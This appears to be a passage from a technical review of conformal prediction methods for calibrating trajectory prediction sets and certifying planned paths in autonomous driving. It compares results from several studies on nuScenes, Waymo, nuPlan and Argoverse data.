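The first test used 100 randomly chosen scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. In each scene, Muthali and colleagues calibrated on the first 13 seconds and made predictions for the last 5.5. They compared their sets with two alternatives. Nakamura and Bansal's method also uses reachability analysis but takes its control bounds from the predictor's own Gaussian distributions. The other alternative is a warning system based on split conformal prediction, which Muthali and colleagues converted into sets. Coverage here means that all three nearest vehicles were inside their sets at the given time, and the target was 95%.

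| Method | Coverage after 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 s | Area after 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 s (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated reachable sets | 96.4% / 96.8% / 98.5% | 39 / 462 / 3,713 |
| Gaussian control bounds | 92.6% / 81.6% / 90.2% | 57 / 886 / 4,285 |
| Split conformal warnings | 100% / 100% / 96.8% | 425 / 683 / 1,814 |

The calibrated sets were smaller than the Gaussian ones and had better coverage, which is strong evidence for calibrating the predictor's uncertainty. The long-run guarantee can't explain their high coverage, because thirteen seconds contain only 26 time steps, in which a miss rate of 1.7% would produce less than half a miss per vehicle. On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which also contains recorded traffic, the calibrated sets had coverage between 96.5% and 99.7%, and their area grew from 61 to 3,885 square metres.

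From 2.5 seconds onwards, the split conformal sets were smaller on both datasets, probably because reachability analysis allows a driver to accelerate or brake at the limit for the whole three seconds. With bounds of ±1 m/s², this gives the ±4.5 metres in the example above. If the acceleration varied independently at each half-second step, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², about 95% of positions would lie within ±2.1 metres.

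Chugh and Dorn use this kind of averaging in their motorway predictor. It draws a new acceleration and turning rate at every time step and summarises the simulated positions with an ellipse. Real drivers often brake for several seconds at a time, so independent draws may understate the spread of positions. The conformal step can correct this by enlarging the ellipses.

In a planning test on 200 Waymo scenes, Muthali and colleagues controlled one vehicle in a simulator while the others repeated their recorded movements. With the calibrated sets, the vehicle covered an average of 54% of the distance to its goal in three seconds and had no collisions. With the Gaussian bounds, it covered 49%, also without a collision. With the split conformal sets, it covered 31% and collided once, after a large set forced it to swerve. Muthali and colleagues attribute the better progress to the smaller sets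 at the first steps. The closest distance to another vehicle averaged 1.5 times what the human driver had kept. Because the recorded vehicles couldn't respond, the test didn't measure performance around drivers who react to the automated vehicle.

In the experiment with Boeing, a plane is about to land while a ground vehicle might enter the runway. The system issues a warning if the vehicle's prediction set extends past a safety line. Muthali and colleagues illustrate the method with one scene but give no coverage rate, set size or count of false alarms, so the experiment shows only that the method can be applied in this setting.

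### Worst-case reachability

Reachability analysis can also use physical limits instead of calibrated bounds. If tyres limit a car to about 8 m/s² in any direction, then after $t$ seconds it must be within $\tfrac12\cdot 8\,t^2$ metres of where it would have been at constant velocity. That distance is 1 metre after half a second and 36 metres after three seconds. These sets don't require calibration data or exchangeability, and they hold for drunk drivers as well as careful ones. But a disc of radius 36 metres covers every lane of most roads, so the planner would often have no way through. With the bounds of ±1 m/s² and ±0.05 radians per second, the set after three seconds was only about 9 metres long.

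Muthali and colleagues didn't test worst-case sets, so any comparison is rough. The disc with a 36-metre radius has an area of about 4,070 square metres, and their calibrated sets on nuScenes averaged 3,713. If that average is for one vehicle, the calibrated set is less than 10% smaller than the disc. If it is the total for three vehicles, each set is about 70% smaller on average. Either way, calibrated bounds may lose much of their advantage after three seconds if the predictor is poor.

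An engineer could also combine the two approaches by keeping only the positions in both sets. A real car never leaves the physically possible set, so removing impossible positions doesn't lower the coverage.

### One ellipse or three

Lützow and colleagues compared several shapes of prediction set on a simulated vehicle that turned left, turned right or went straight at an intersection. The predictions held the vehicle's recent speed and turning rate constant. Each of the 500 runs had 2,000 calibration cases and 10,000 test cases. Calibration had to achieve at least 95% coverage with a probability of 99.9999%, which is stricter than requiring 95% coverage on average.

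The following results are for the vehicle's position three seconds (30 time steps) ahead. The set sizes are areas, because positions on a road have two dimensions, though the paper calls them volumes. The paper gives no unit, so only the ratios between sizes are informative.

| Shape | Use of the 2,000 cases | Average area | Proven guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ellipse | half for shape, half for threshold | 6.82 | yes |
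| One ellipse | all for both | 5.64 | yes |
| Three ellipses | half for shape, half for threshold | 2.79 | yes |
| Three ellipses | all for both | 2.76 | no |

Circles were larger than any of these. All the methods reached 95% coverage in every run.

The fall from 5.64 to 2.76 comes almost entirely from using three ellipses, since ordinary split conformal prediction with three ellipses reaches 2.79. That version has a proven guarantee and takes under 0.01 seconds to calibrate, while the method that reaches 2.76 typically takes between 26 and 59 seconds. An engineer with this much data would have little reason to choose the slower method.

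How the cases are split matters more. When Lützow and colleagues used 1,500 cases for the shape and only 500 for the threshold, the three ellipses grew to 3.33. With so few threshold cases, the strict confidence target allows hardly any to fall outside the set.

### Choosing the shape without losing the guarantee

The split methods choose the shape on separate cases, as Cleaveland and colleagues did with their weights, so that the calibration cases stay exchangeable with the new one. If the shape were chosen on the calibration cases, an engineer could draw a tiny disc around each of the 2,000 calibration errors. The discs would contain every calibration case and have almost no total area, but they would miss nearly every new case. An ellipse is much less flexible, but it still fits the cases used to choose it better than it fits new ones.

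Lützow and colleagues found a way to use all the cases for both purposes by correcting for the reuse. To build a single ellipse, their method works as follows:

1. Find the smallest ellipse, centred on the forecast, that contains all the calibration errors.
2. Remove three errors, starting with the ones that determined the ellipse. There are three because an ellipse with a fixed centre has three adjustable numbers.
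3. Fit a new ellipse to the remaining errors, and repeat for a set number of rounds $r$.

If the shape has $p$ adjustable numbers, the average miscoverage rate is at most

$$\frac{p\,(r+1)}{n+1}.$$

For a circle, $p$ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary split procedure. With 2,000 cases and ε at 0.05, the engineer can remove 99 errors. For the ellipse, $p$ is 3, which allows 32 rounds and 96 removed errors. The correction reduces the number of removals by only three, a much smaller loss than giving up half the calibration set.

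More flexible shapes need many more calibration cases. An ellipsoid for a whole trajectory of 12 positions has 24 coordinates and 300 adjustable numbers. Even with no removals, an average miscoverage rate of 5% would require at least 5,999 calibration cases. The formula also requires the set of acceptable shape parameters to be convex for every case, and a union of three ellipses doesn't meet this condition. For such shapes, Lützow and colleagues offer a second method, which penalises errors outside the set instead of removing them. It has a proven guarantee if the engineer fixes a list of penalty weights before calibration. The version in the last row of the table has no such guarantee because it picks the weights during calibration, using the same cases, and only estimates how many cases the solution depends on.

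### One box for each manoeuvre

Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, let the network learn the shape during training, so calibration only has to set a threshold. For each scene, the network outputs several possible trajectories. At every time step and in both coordinates, it also gives a bounded drift $a_j$ and a noise level $\sigma_j$. If $\mu_{k,j}$ is coordinate $j$ of trajectory $k$, the score is

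$$S=\min_k\;\max_j\;\frac{|y_j-\mu_{k,j}|-a_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

The maximum finds the worst coordinate of each candidate trajectory, and the minimum selects the candidate that fits best. The prediction set is a union of boxes around the candidates, each extending $a_j+\hat q\,\sigma_j$ to either side. As with the maximum scores in the previous section, the guarantee covers the whole trajectory. It applies to the boxes together, so a planner can't ignore the box for a left turn just because the turn seems unlikely.

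Zhang and Alanwar predicted 12 positions over six seconds on Argoverse 2, a dataset of recorded traffic. At a 90% target, their prediction sets had 90.1% coverage and a volume of about $10^{21.5}$ in 24 dimensions. A single box reached the same coverage with a volume of $10^{37.8}$, and boxes from a Gaussian mixture network needed $10^{35.4}$. If the coordinates are in metres, these volumes correspond to average side lengths of about 8 metres for the new sets, 38 for the single box and 30 for the mixture.

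The single box is a weak baseline because it has the same width at every time step, even though errors grow with time, so comparing the new sets with it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from having several boxes. The mixture is a fairer comparison because its boxes also vary in width. Results were less consistent on pedestrian recordings. The new sets were smallest in four of the five scenes, but in the fifth, the mixture's volume was more than a thousand times smaller than theirs.

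Zhang and Alanwar report no set volumes for nuScenes, but they tested how a change in vehicle speed affects coverage. They calibrated on half of the trajectories with past speeds below 5 metres per second. With a target of 90%, coverage was 89.7% on the other half of these slow trajectories and 99.8% on the faster ones. They interpret this as robustness and explain that fast vehicles follow straighter paths and are easier to predict. But coverage this far above the target means that the sets for fast vehicles were much larger than necessary. The theorem also doesn't guarantee coverage for the fast vehicles, because slow and fast trajectories are not exchangeable.

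They also tested only one direction, applying a threshold calibrated on slow traffic to fast vehicles. Nearly all the fast vehicles scored below it, so a threshold calibrated on fast vehicles would have been lower and would almost certainly have given less than 90% coverage for slow ones.

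## What a 90% rate averages over

In Zhang and Alanwar's speed test, a threshold calibrated on slow vehicles was much too high for fast ones. Calibrating on both together would have lowered the threshold, leaving the slow vehicles with less than 90% coverage and the fast ones with more. This can happen because the split procedure guarantees only *marginal coverage*, an average over all the situations in the data and all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. *Conditional coverage*, the coverage within one situation such as unprotected left turns, can be much lower, as in the earlier example with 93% for cars and 63% for trucks.

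Recorded traffic shows the same pattern. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, forecast the positions of 49,787 nuScenes vehicles six seconds ahead by assuming that each kept its speed and heading. A circle with 90% coverage needed a radius of about 24 metres. However, 90% of the errors were below 20.2 metres for vehicles that drove straight and below 29.7 metres for vehicles that turned. The 24-metre circle therefore contains more than 90% of the vehicles that drove straight but between 67% and 90% of those that turned, since a radius of 20.3 metres contained 66.9% of the turning vehicles. At a junction, the prediction sets matter most when another vehicle turns across the planned path, and in that case they fail more often than the 10% average.

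### A threshold for each group

The obvious remedy is to sort the calibration cases into groups and run the split procedure separately in each. The rank argument then applies within each group, and Vovk proves that the miss rate in every group is at most ε. The engineer has to define the groups before calibration.

In Vovk's version, the group may depend on the outcome. This is useful because nobody knows in advance whether a car will turn. In the nuScenes example, the prediction set could include every position within 29.7 metres of the forecast that a car would reach by turning, and every position within 20.2 metres that it would reach by driving straight. This set is smaller than a 29.7-metre circle and would still cover about 90% of the drivers in each group.

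Grouping helps only if errors differ between groups. In Long and colleagues' data, 90% of errors were below 23.9 metres in Boston and 23.7 metres in Singapore, so using separate thresholds for the two cities would improve almost nothing.

*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calibrates separately for each type of scenario on nuPlan, a dataset with more than 1,300 hours of real driving. It uses GameFormer, a transformer that applies game theory to jointly forecast the movements of several road users and outputs several possible trajectories for each.

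They measure errors along and across a route taken from the map, so the prediction region bends with the road. For example, a car that is five metres behind its forecast in the middle of a left turn has an error of five metres along the route and none across it. To cover the whole trajectory, they use a copula, as Tonkens and colleagues did, and calibrate it on a separate part of the calibration data.

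The following results are for targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. Coverage means that the true trajectory stayed inside the region around at least one forecast at every time step.

| Scenario | Coverage at 80 / 90 / 95% target | Average area (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1% / 96.9% / 99.0% | 29 / 96 / 529 |
| Pick-up and drop-off zones | 84.8% / 92.8% / 96.5% | 41 / 118 / 390 |
| Lane changes | 82.7% / 88.3% / 93.7% | 69 / 233 / 657 |
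| Intersections | 83.0% / 91.6% / 95.8% | 303 / 691 / 1,313 |

Shu and colleagues call the pick-up and drop-off group "roundabout", although its recordings carry only pick-up and drop-off labels.

At the 90% target, the regions at intersections were seven times as large as in normal driving. A region of 691 square metres would cover almost 200 metres of a lane 3.5 metres wide. A threshold shared by all four scenarios would probably have been too small at intersections and too large on ordinary roads. But Shu and colleagues report no results for a shared threshold, so the study doesn't show how much grouping by scenario improved coverage.

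Coverage also remained uneven after the grouping. At the 90% target, the regions missed 11.7% of trajectories during lane changes and only 3.1% in normal driving. Shu and colleagues describe all the results as very close to the targets. The shortfall for lane changes could be due to chance, but checking that would require the number of test cases, which they don't give.

Their nonconformity score is another possible cause. It uses whichever forecast fits best at each time step and in each direction, but the coverage test requires a single forecast to fit throughout. Suppose one forecast has a driver braking in the same lane and another has the driver changing lanes at constant speed. If the driver brakes and changes lanes, the first forecast is accurate along the road and the second is accurate across it, so the error is small in both directions. But neither forecast fits the whole manoeuvre,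 so the test may count a miss, and calibration doesn't account for this difference between the score and the test.

The areas in the table are also averages for one forecast, whereas a planner has to avoid the regions around all of them.

Shu and colleagues then estimate how long each forecast stays usable, using a formula based on interval width and typical error. At the 80% target, forecasts were usable for 3.9 of their eight seconds in normal driving, 1.1 seconds at intersections and 0.8 seconds during lane changes. These times depend on a risk limit they chose, so the differences between scenarios are more informative than the times themselves.

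### The cost of smaller groups

Each group needs enough calibration cases of its own. Suppose an engineer splits 1,000 cases by four scenarios, three kinds of weather, two vehicle types and three speed ranges. The resulting 72 groups have an average of about 14 cases each. For 90% coverage, the required rank in a group of 14 is ⌈15 × 0.9⌉ = 14, so the threshold is the largest error in the group. A group with fewer than nine cases has an infinite threshold. Trucks turning left in snow may well be such a group, even though the engineer particularly wants a separate threshold for them.

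Coverage also varies more by chance in smaller groups. By the Beta formula, its standard deviation is about 4 percentage points for a group of 50 cases, compared with 0.9 for all 1,000 cases together.

Overlapping groups make better use of the data because each calibration case counts towards several groups, which keeps the groups large. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives each new case the largest threshold of any group it belongs to, with a small increase in the rank. If the threshold is 1.2 seconds for rain and 1.8 seconds for trucks, a truck in the rain gets 1.8 seconds. The guarantee covers trucks on average and rain on average, but it covers trucks in the rain only if they are also listed as a group.

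### Why no method can cover every situation

An engineer might want to continue dividing until each situation has its own guarantee:

$$P\big(y_{n+1}\in C(x_{n+1})\;\big|\;x_{n+1}=x\big)\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for almost every } x,$$

where $C(x)$ is the prediction set for observation $x$. If this has to hold for every possible distribution, and the observations are continuous measurements such as speed, no useful method exists. Vovk proved this by building on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman from *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). At almost every $x$, the interval for an outcome such as arrival time would have to be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − ε.

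Suppose a driver approaches the merge at 24.137 metres per second, and no calibration driver had exactly the same speed and position. We can choose a range of observations around this driver's so narrow that only one driver in a million falls inside it. A calibration set of 1,000 cases will contain no driver from that range 99.9% of the time. When it contains none, the data will look the same whether drivers in the range behave like everyone else or all arrive after 19 seconds for some unknown reason. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in both cases therefore has to include 19 seconds in its prediction set about 90% of the time.

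The same is true of any other arrival time, so if arrival times can range from 0 to 20 seconds, the prediction set must be about 18 seconds long on average. If there is no upper limit, the average length is infinite.

A good predictor may come close to 90% coverage in every situation, including for the driver at 24.137 metres per second, but calibration can't guarantee this without assumptions about how drivers behave. The problem disappears if the observation $x$ can take only a few values. If $x$ were just "car" or "truck", each value would occur many times in the calibration set, and calibrating each group separately would guarantee the rate for both.

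*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results even when the target is only the mean or the median outcome at a given $x$, rather than a full prediction set.

Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of cases, without specifying the groups. A simple way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. If a group with a 5% share had a miss rate above 10%, its misses alone would exceed 0.5% of all cases. But a 99.5% interval is 71% wider than a 90% interval if the errors follow a bell curve, and the difference is greater for errors with long tails. They proved that when the observations are continuous, essentially no method that meets the requirement can produce shorter prediction sets on average.

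The requirement is so demanding because it includes every conceivable group. Someone planning a merge cares about drivers in similar traffic, not about a group that combines speeding lorries with parked taxis. Barber and colleagues showed that useful prediction sets are possible if the engineer restricts the groups to a family that is simple enough relative to the number of calibration cases. One such family consists of groups that each contain all cases within some distance of a given point. Even this distance-based family is too rich if each observation consists of more than twice as many numbers as there are calibration cases, which could easily happen with camera images.

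### Giving more weight to similar cases

Localised methods weight calibration cases by their similarity to the new case instead of dividing them into fixed groups. *Conformal prediction with localization* (2019) introduced calibration on a region around the new case. Suppose the calibration set contains 500 drivers on an open road and 500 in a queue, and the new driver is in a queue. If each queue case has a weight of 1 and each open-road case has a weight of 0.1, the queue cases hold 500 of the 550 units of weight. The threshold is roughly the error below which 90% of the total weight lies, so it mostly reflects driving in queues.

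Weighting alone would invalidate the rank argument, because centring the weights on the new case treats it differently from the calibration cases. The original method therefore has to adjust the level used to set the threshold. A later method avoids this adjustment by adding randomness, as *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) explains.

That method comes from *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023). It draws a random point near the new observation and centres the weights there. Each observation's weight is proportional to how likely it was to produce that point, so observations closer to it get more weight. Given the random point, the new case therefore behaves like a draw from the weighted data. The 90% rate holds on average over traffic around that point, whatever the distribution. The engineer chooses the size of this neighbourhood.

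Angelopoulos and colleagues call this a simple and explicit guarantee of approximate conditional coverage. Without the random point, the formal guarantee is only marginal, and proving anything stronger requires strong technical conditions. With the random point, however, two identical situations can get different intervals. If a planner recalculates 25 times a second, the interval could jump back and forth while the driver does nothing new.

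Even the random version guarantees coverage only for a neighbourhood of similar situations. To conclude anything about a single situation, the engineer has to assume that errors change smoothly between situations. This is plausible for small differences in speed, but less so near a traffic light, where a driver just before the stop line and one just past it may behave very differently.

Finding enough similar cases is also difficult. Bang and colleagues' network takes eight numbers as input at each time step. If a similar case had to lie in the same half of the range for all eight, and the numbers were independent, only one case in 256 would qualify. A set of 1,000 cases would contain about four, which is too few for a finite threshold at 90%.

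One way around this is to measure similarity with fewer numbers. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, use a model that processes images and text to judge whether a planned path will lead to a collision within 2.5 seconds. They compress the model's internal representation of each scene to two numbers and give more weight to calibration scenes whose numbers are close to those of the current scene. They also calibrate safe and unsafe paths separately, because unsafe paths are rarer.

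Marques and colleagues ran their tests in the CARLA simulator, with pedestrians, walls and suddenly braking vehicles but no human drivers. They aimed to flag 90% of the paths that led to a collision. With one of the two models they tried, the local weights raised the share of collisions flagged from 77.5% to 89.6%, but also raised the share of safe paths that triggered a false alarm from 27.7% to 51.8%. A stricter threshold without local weights would have increased both figures too, and they didn't compare the methods at equal false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using similar scenes.

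Exchangeability is also doubtful in this test, because the test scenes came from scenarios absent from the calibration data. That may be why the version without local weights fell so far below its target.

### How often a calibration set reaches 90%

Every threshold depends on which cases happened to enter the calibration set. Long and colleagues measured this effect on the nuScenes vehicles by drawing 1,000 random calibration sets of 1,000 trajectories each. For each set, they measured coverage on the remaining 48,787 trajectories. All the methods aimed for 90% coverage, and the corrected ones were meant to reach it with at least 90% of calibration sets.

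| Method | Average coverage | Calibration sets that reached 90% | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split procedure | 90.1% | 55.4% | 24.0 m |
| Exact binomial correction | 91.2% | 89.0% | 24.8 m |
| Bernstein correction | 92.7% | 99.7% | 26.2 m |
| Vovk's simple recipe | 93.4% | 100% | 26.8 m |
| Fixed margin of 1 m | 91.3% | 92.9% | 24.9 m |
| Fixed margin of 3 m | 93.4% | 100% | 26.9 m |

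With the ordinary procedure, coverage averaged 90.1%, but only 55.4% of the calibration sets reached the 90% target. The Beta formula predicts that about 52% of sets should reach it if the threshold is the 901st smallest error, and about 56% if it is the 902nd. Both measured figures fit the 902nd better, so the experiment may have used a threshold one rank too high, though this makes little practical difference.

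The exact binomial correction increased the radius by only 0.8 metres, or about 3%. It raised the share of sets that reached 90% coverage from 55.4% to 89.0%, and chance could explain the gap from the intended 90%. Vovk's simple recipe added 2.8 metres, and a correction based on Bernstein's inequality, also an approximation, added 2.2 metres.

The fixed margins come from distributionally robust optimisation, which protects against the worst distribution within a given distance of the calibration data. Here it leaves the rank unchanged and adds a fixed distance to the radius. The 1-metre margin did as well as the exact correction, but Long and colleagues chose both margins by hand. A margin with a proven guarantee depends on how densely the errors are distributed, which an engineer usually doesn't know.

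The choice of correction matters more with little data. To reach 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the exact correction needs at least 29 calibration cases and the simple recipe needs at least 170. For 99% coverage, the minimums rise to 299 and 15,178. An engineer who wanted 95% confidence for each of the 72 groups in the earlier example would need at least 2,088 cases at a 90% target, even if the cases were spread evenly across the groups.

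In Long and colleagues' example of a turning vehicle, the prediction set is a circle whose radius grows from about 1 metre after half a second to about 27 metres after six seconds. The first circle fits inside a 3.5-metre lane, and the last is about 15 lanes wide. They calibrated each time step separately, so the 90% rate applies to each circle and not to the whole path.

These circles are so large partly because such a simple predictor can't anticipate turning or braking. A learned predictor should need much smaller circles, but about half of its calibration sets would still give less than 90% coverage, because the Beta formula doesn't depend on how good the predictor is.

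## Certifying the plan that the planner selects

Even when a calibration set reaches its target coverage, the planner's choice of trajectory can invalidate the guarantee. The planner compares many trajectories and favors those with large predicted clearance, the distance to the nearest other road user. For some of them, the predicted clearance is large only because the prediction is wrong.

Suppose a vehicle can pass a cyclist on the left or the right, and both paths would actually leave the same clearance. The predictor is equally likely to place the cyclist too far left or too far right, and either error makes one side look wider and the other narrower. For each path, the engineer calibrates a lower bound on the clearance that fails 10% of the time. The planner always takes the side that looks wider, so a large error in either direction causes a failure, and the bound for the selected path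 fails 20% of the time.

More candidates can make this much worse. Suppose 15 trajectories all have a true clearance of 1 metre, and the errors in their predicted clearances are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Subtracting 0.64 metres from the prediction gives a valid 90% lower bound for each trajectory. But the largest predicted clearance averages 1.87 metres, and the bound for that trajectory holds only if none of the 15 errors exceeds 0.64 metres, which has a probability of $0.9^{15}$, or 21%. The errors in a real scene are related, as with the merge points on the motorway, so the loss of coverage should usually be smaller.

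Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that, in decision analysis, the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that selection creates this bias even if every estimate is correct on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the coverage of conformal sets can also fall far below the target on selected cases.

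### Regions that protect every plan

A prediction region around the cyclist avoids the problem. If the region contains the cyclist's true position, every path that stays outside it is safe, whichever one the planner selects. The 2023 planner of Lindemann and colleagues relies on this. But the region must allow for errors in every direction, including many that would never affect the selected plan. This is one reason the robots in the test by Tonkens and colleagues often stopped well short of their goals.

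The coverage guarantee also has to apply to the region as a whole. *KEPT* (Kim and Kim, 2026) calibrates a safety margin separately for small cells of a map, for robots that map tunnel walls through smoke or fog. Kim and Kim point out that average coverage across the cells doesn't carry over to the cell the vehicle enters. The planner chooses that cell using the same map whose errors the calibration measured. They therefore add coverage along the vehicle's actual path as an assumption.

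### Calibrating the whole pipeline

*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, which Pei Yu Chang and Qadeer Ahmed published in August 2026, calibrates the clearance of the selected plan instead. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the whole pipeline: the candidate trajectories, the predictor, the estimate of clearance, the selection rule and any fallback.
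2. Run it on each calibration case, using only what was known at planning time. The pipeline returns one trajectory and its predicted margin $\hat m$.
3. Calculate the margin $m$ that this trajectory would have had from the recorded road users. The nonconformity score is $S=\hat m-m$, the amount by which the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Use the score of rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$ as the correction $\hat q$. Each new selected trajectory gets the lower bound $\hat m-\hat q$.

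Because the planner also selects a trajectory in each calibration case, the scores already include the optimistic bias that selection causes. In the example with 15 trajectories, the correction would be about 1.23 metres instead of 0.64, and the 90% guarantee would apply to the trajectory the planner picks.

The guarantee covers only this exact pipeline. If an engineer gives more weight to comfort or adds a sixteenth candidate, the calibration must be repeated. Chang and Ahmed mention a more flexible option, which takes the largest score among all the candidates in each case. The bounds then hold for every candidate at once, so the selection rule can change freely, but the correction is at least as large as before.

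The candidates come from PDM-Closed, a planner described in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023). It generates 15 trajectories by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane, one metre apart. PDM-Closed normally simulates these trajectories against constant-velocity forecasts and picks the one with the best combined score for safety, progress and comfort.

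Chang and Ahmed select trajectories with a different rule, based first on the safety margin and then on progress and effort. The selected trajectory differed from PDM-Closed's in about 90% of cases. The certificates therefore appear to apply to the new rule's selections, although the paper also describes PDM-Closed's selection mechanism as unchanged.

### The barrier function and CVaR

A barrier function is zero or positive when a system is in a safe state and negative when it isn't. Controllers often use one as a constraint and allow only actions that keep it from becoming negative. Chang and Ahmed use theirs to measure clearance. They treat road users as rectangles and calculate the gap along the automated vehicle's length, $h_s$, and the gap across its width, $h_d$. The barrier function combines them:

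$$h_c=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(e^{\alpha h_s}+e^{\alpha h_d}\right)-\frac{\ln 2}{\alpha}.$$

The parameter α controls how smooth the function is. The result never exceeds the larger gap, which never exceeds the true distance between the rectangles. For example, suppose two parallel cars are each 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, with centres 8 metres apart lengthwise and 3.5 metres apart sideways. The gaps are 3 metres lengthwise and 1.5 metres sideways, and the true distance is 3.35 metres. With α at 10 per metre, the barrier function gives 2.93 metres. A trajectory's margin is the smallest such value over all time steps and road users.

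Any lower bound on the barrier function is therefore also a lower bound on the true clearance. The barrier function's smoothness would help an optimiser that adjusts a trajectory gradually, but a planner that picks one of 15 trajectories doesn't need it. Using the true distance for $m$ in step 3 would give the same guarantee with a bound at least as high.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes in a distribution. For a margin $M$ and a tail share β,

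$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(M)=\frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^\beta F_M^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_M^{-1}(u)$ is the value that $M$ falls below with probability $u$. Suppose the predictor samples ten possible futures, and the three worst give margins of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5 metres. With β at 0.3, the CVaR is their average, 0.9 metres. With β at 0.1, it is 0.4 metres. The most likely future alone might suggest a margin of 2.5 metres.

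CVaR doesn't affect the coverage guarantee, but it lowers the estimate most in scenes where some sampled futures are dangerous. As a result, a single correction works better across easy and difficult scenes.

Without calibration, CVaR can still be too optimistic. *RAP* (2022) tested a CVaR planner with a simulated pedestrian and found that, with fewer than 16 samples, the planner underestimated the collision risk and sacrificed safety to follow its desired path more closely. Chang and Ahmed do not name their predictor or say how many samples they used.

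### One drive as one calibration case

As in the merge, prediction errors at successive moments of one drive are not exchangeable. Chang and Ahmed therefore treat each driving session as one calibration case and, as with the maximum scores for whole trajectories, use its largest score:

$$S_j=\max_{w}\,(\hat m_{j,w}-m_{j,w}),$$

where $w$ runs over the planning moments in session $j$. The sessions have to be exchangeable, but moments within a session can depend on one another in any way. With probability at least 1 − ε, the lower bound then holds at every evaluated moment of a new session.

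Using only the largest score from each session greatly reduces the number of scores. One of the study's tests contains 5,409 planning moments from 30 sessions, so it would provide only 30 scores. With a 99% target, 5,409 exchangeable moments would give a finite threshold, the 5,356th smallest score, but 30 sessions would give an infinite one. The largest score also tends to grow with the length of the session, because a longer drive has more chances to contain a bad prediction.

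An engineer who needs coverage only for a single moment in a new drive can use other methods. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) draws one observation from each group and recommends repeating the draw when coverage guarantees are needed. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, extend conformal prediction to repeated measurements within groups. Neither approach guarantees that the bound will hold throughout the drive.

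In their main experiment, Chang and Ahmed used only one planning moment per session, so each maximum was taken over a single score. The results therefore support the calibration of the selected plan, but they don't test whether the session maximum gives useful bounds for a whole drive.

### Results from 300 sessions

Chang and Ahmed used 100 nuPlan sessions each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and randomly assigned 150 to calibration and 150 to testing. Each plan covered four seconds. The predictor considered at most 12 moving road users, but the realised clearance accounted for every recorded vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle, so the scores also reflect any road users the predictor left out.

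In the following results, a plan receives a certificate if its lower bound is at least zero. A certificate is false if the plan overlaps a recorded road user.

| Estimate of the margin | Target | Correction | Coverage | Plans certified | Sessions with a false certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 90% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% | 0.7% |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.0% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
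| CVaR, worst 10% | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| Single forecast | 95% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% | 0.7% |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 86.0% | 2.0% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% | 1.3% |

Coverage was above the target in every row. With 150 calibration and 150 test sessions, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points from chance at the 90% target, so the differences between the methods mean little. The gap between the barrier function and the true distance raises coverage.

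The drop in the correction from 1.43 to 0.03 metres is a poor measure of quality, because CVaR starts from a more pessimistic estimate and so leaves less to subtract. An estimate that was always far too low would need no positive correction. The average lower bound would be the natural comparison, but the paper doesn't report it. The share of certified plans is more informative than the correction, and its rise from 68.7% to 87.3% suggests that CVaR does make the bounds more useful. This comparison is still imperfect, because the estimate also influences which trajectory the pipeline selects.

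Calibrating separately for each city, with 50 calibration and 50 test sessions, showed a similar advantage. At the 90% target, the correction for the single forecast ranged from 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh to 2.70 metres in Singapore, where a few large errors determined its size. With CVaR over the worst 10%, the correction stayed between 0.02 and 0.24 metres. Chang and Ahmed present these figures as diagnostics and don't claim that the pooled guarantee holds within each city.

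The study has no baseline that calibrates the candidates without accounting for selection, so it doesn't show how much selection would have reduced coverage. It also doesn't compare the certificates with prediction regions on the same sessions.

### How often a certified plan is unsafe

The guarantee limits the chance that a plan is both certified and unsafe. Chang and Ahmed stress that this is different from the chance that a certified plan is unsafe. At the 95% target, the single forecast led to certificates for 40.7% of plans. If false certificates occurred in the full 5% of sessions that the guarantee allows, about 12% of the certified plans would be unsafe. In fact, only one of the 61 certified plans was unsafe.

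*Predictive Semantic Safety* has a similar limitation, since its guarantee is not conditional on the robot accepting a new prediction. The monitor by Marques and colleagues controls a different rate, the share of unsafe plans that it fails to flag, but a passenger would probably care most about the share of approved plans that are unsafe.

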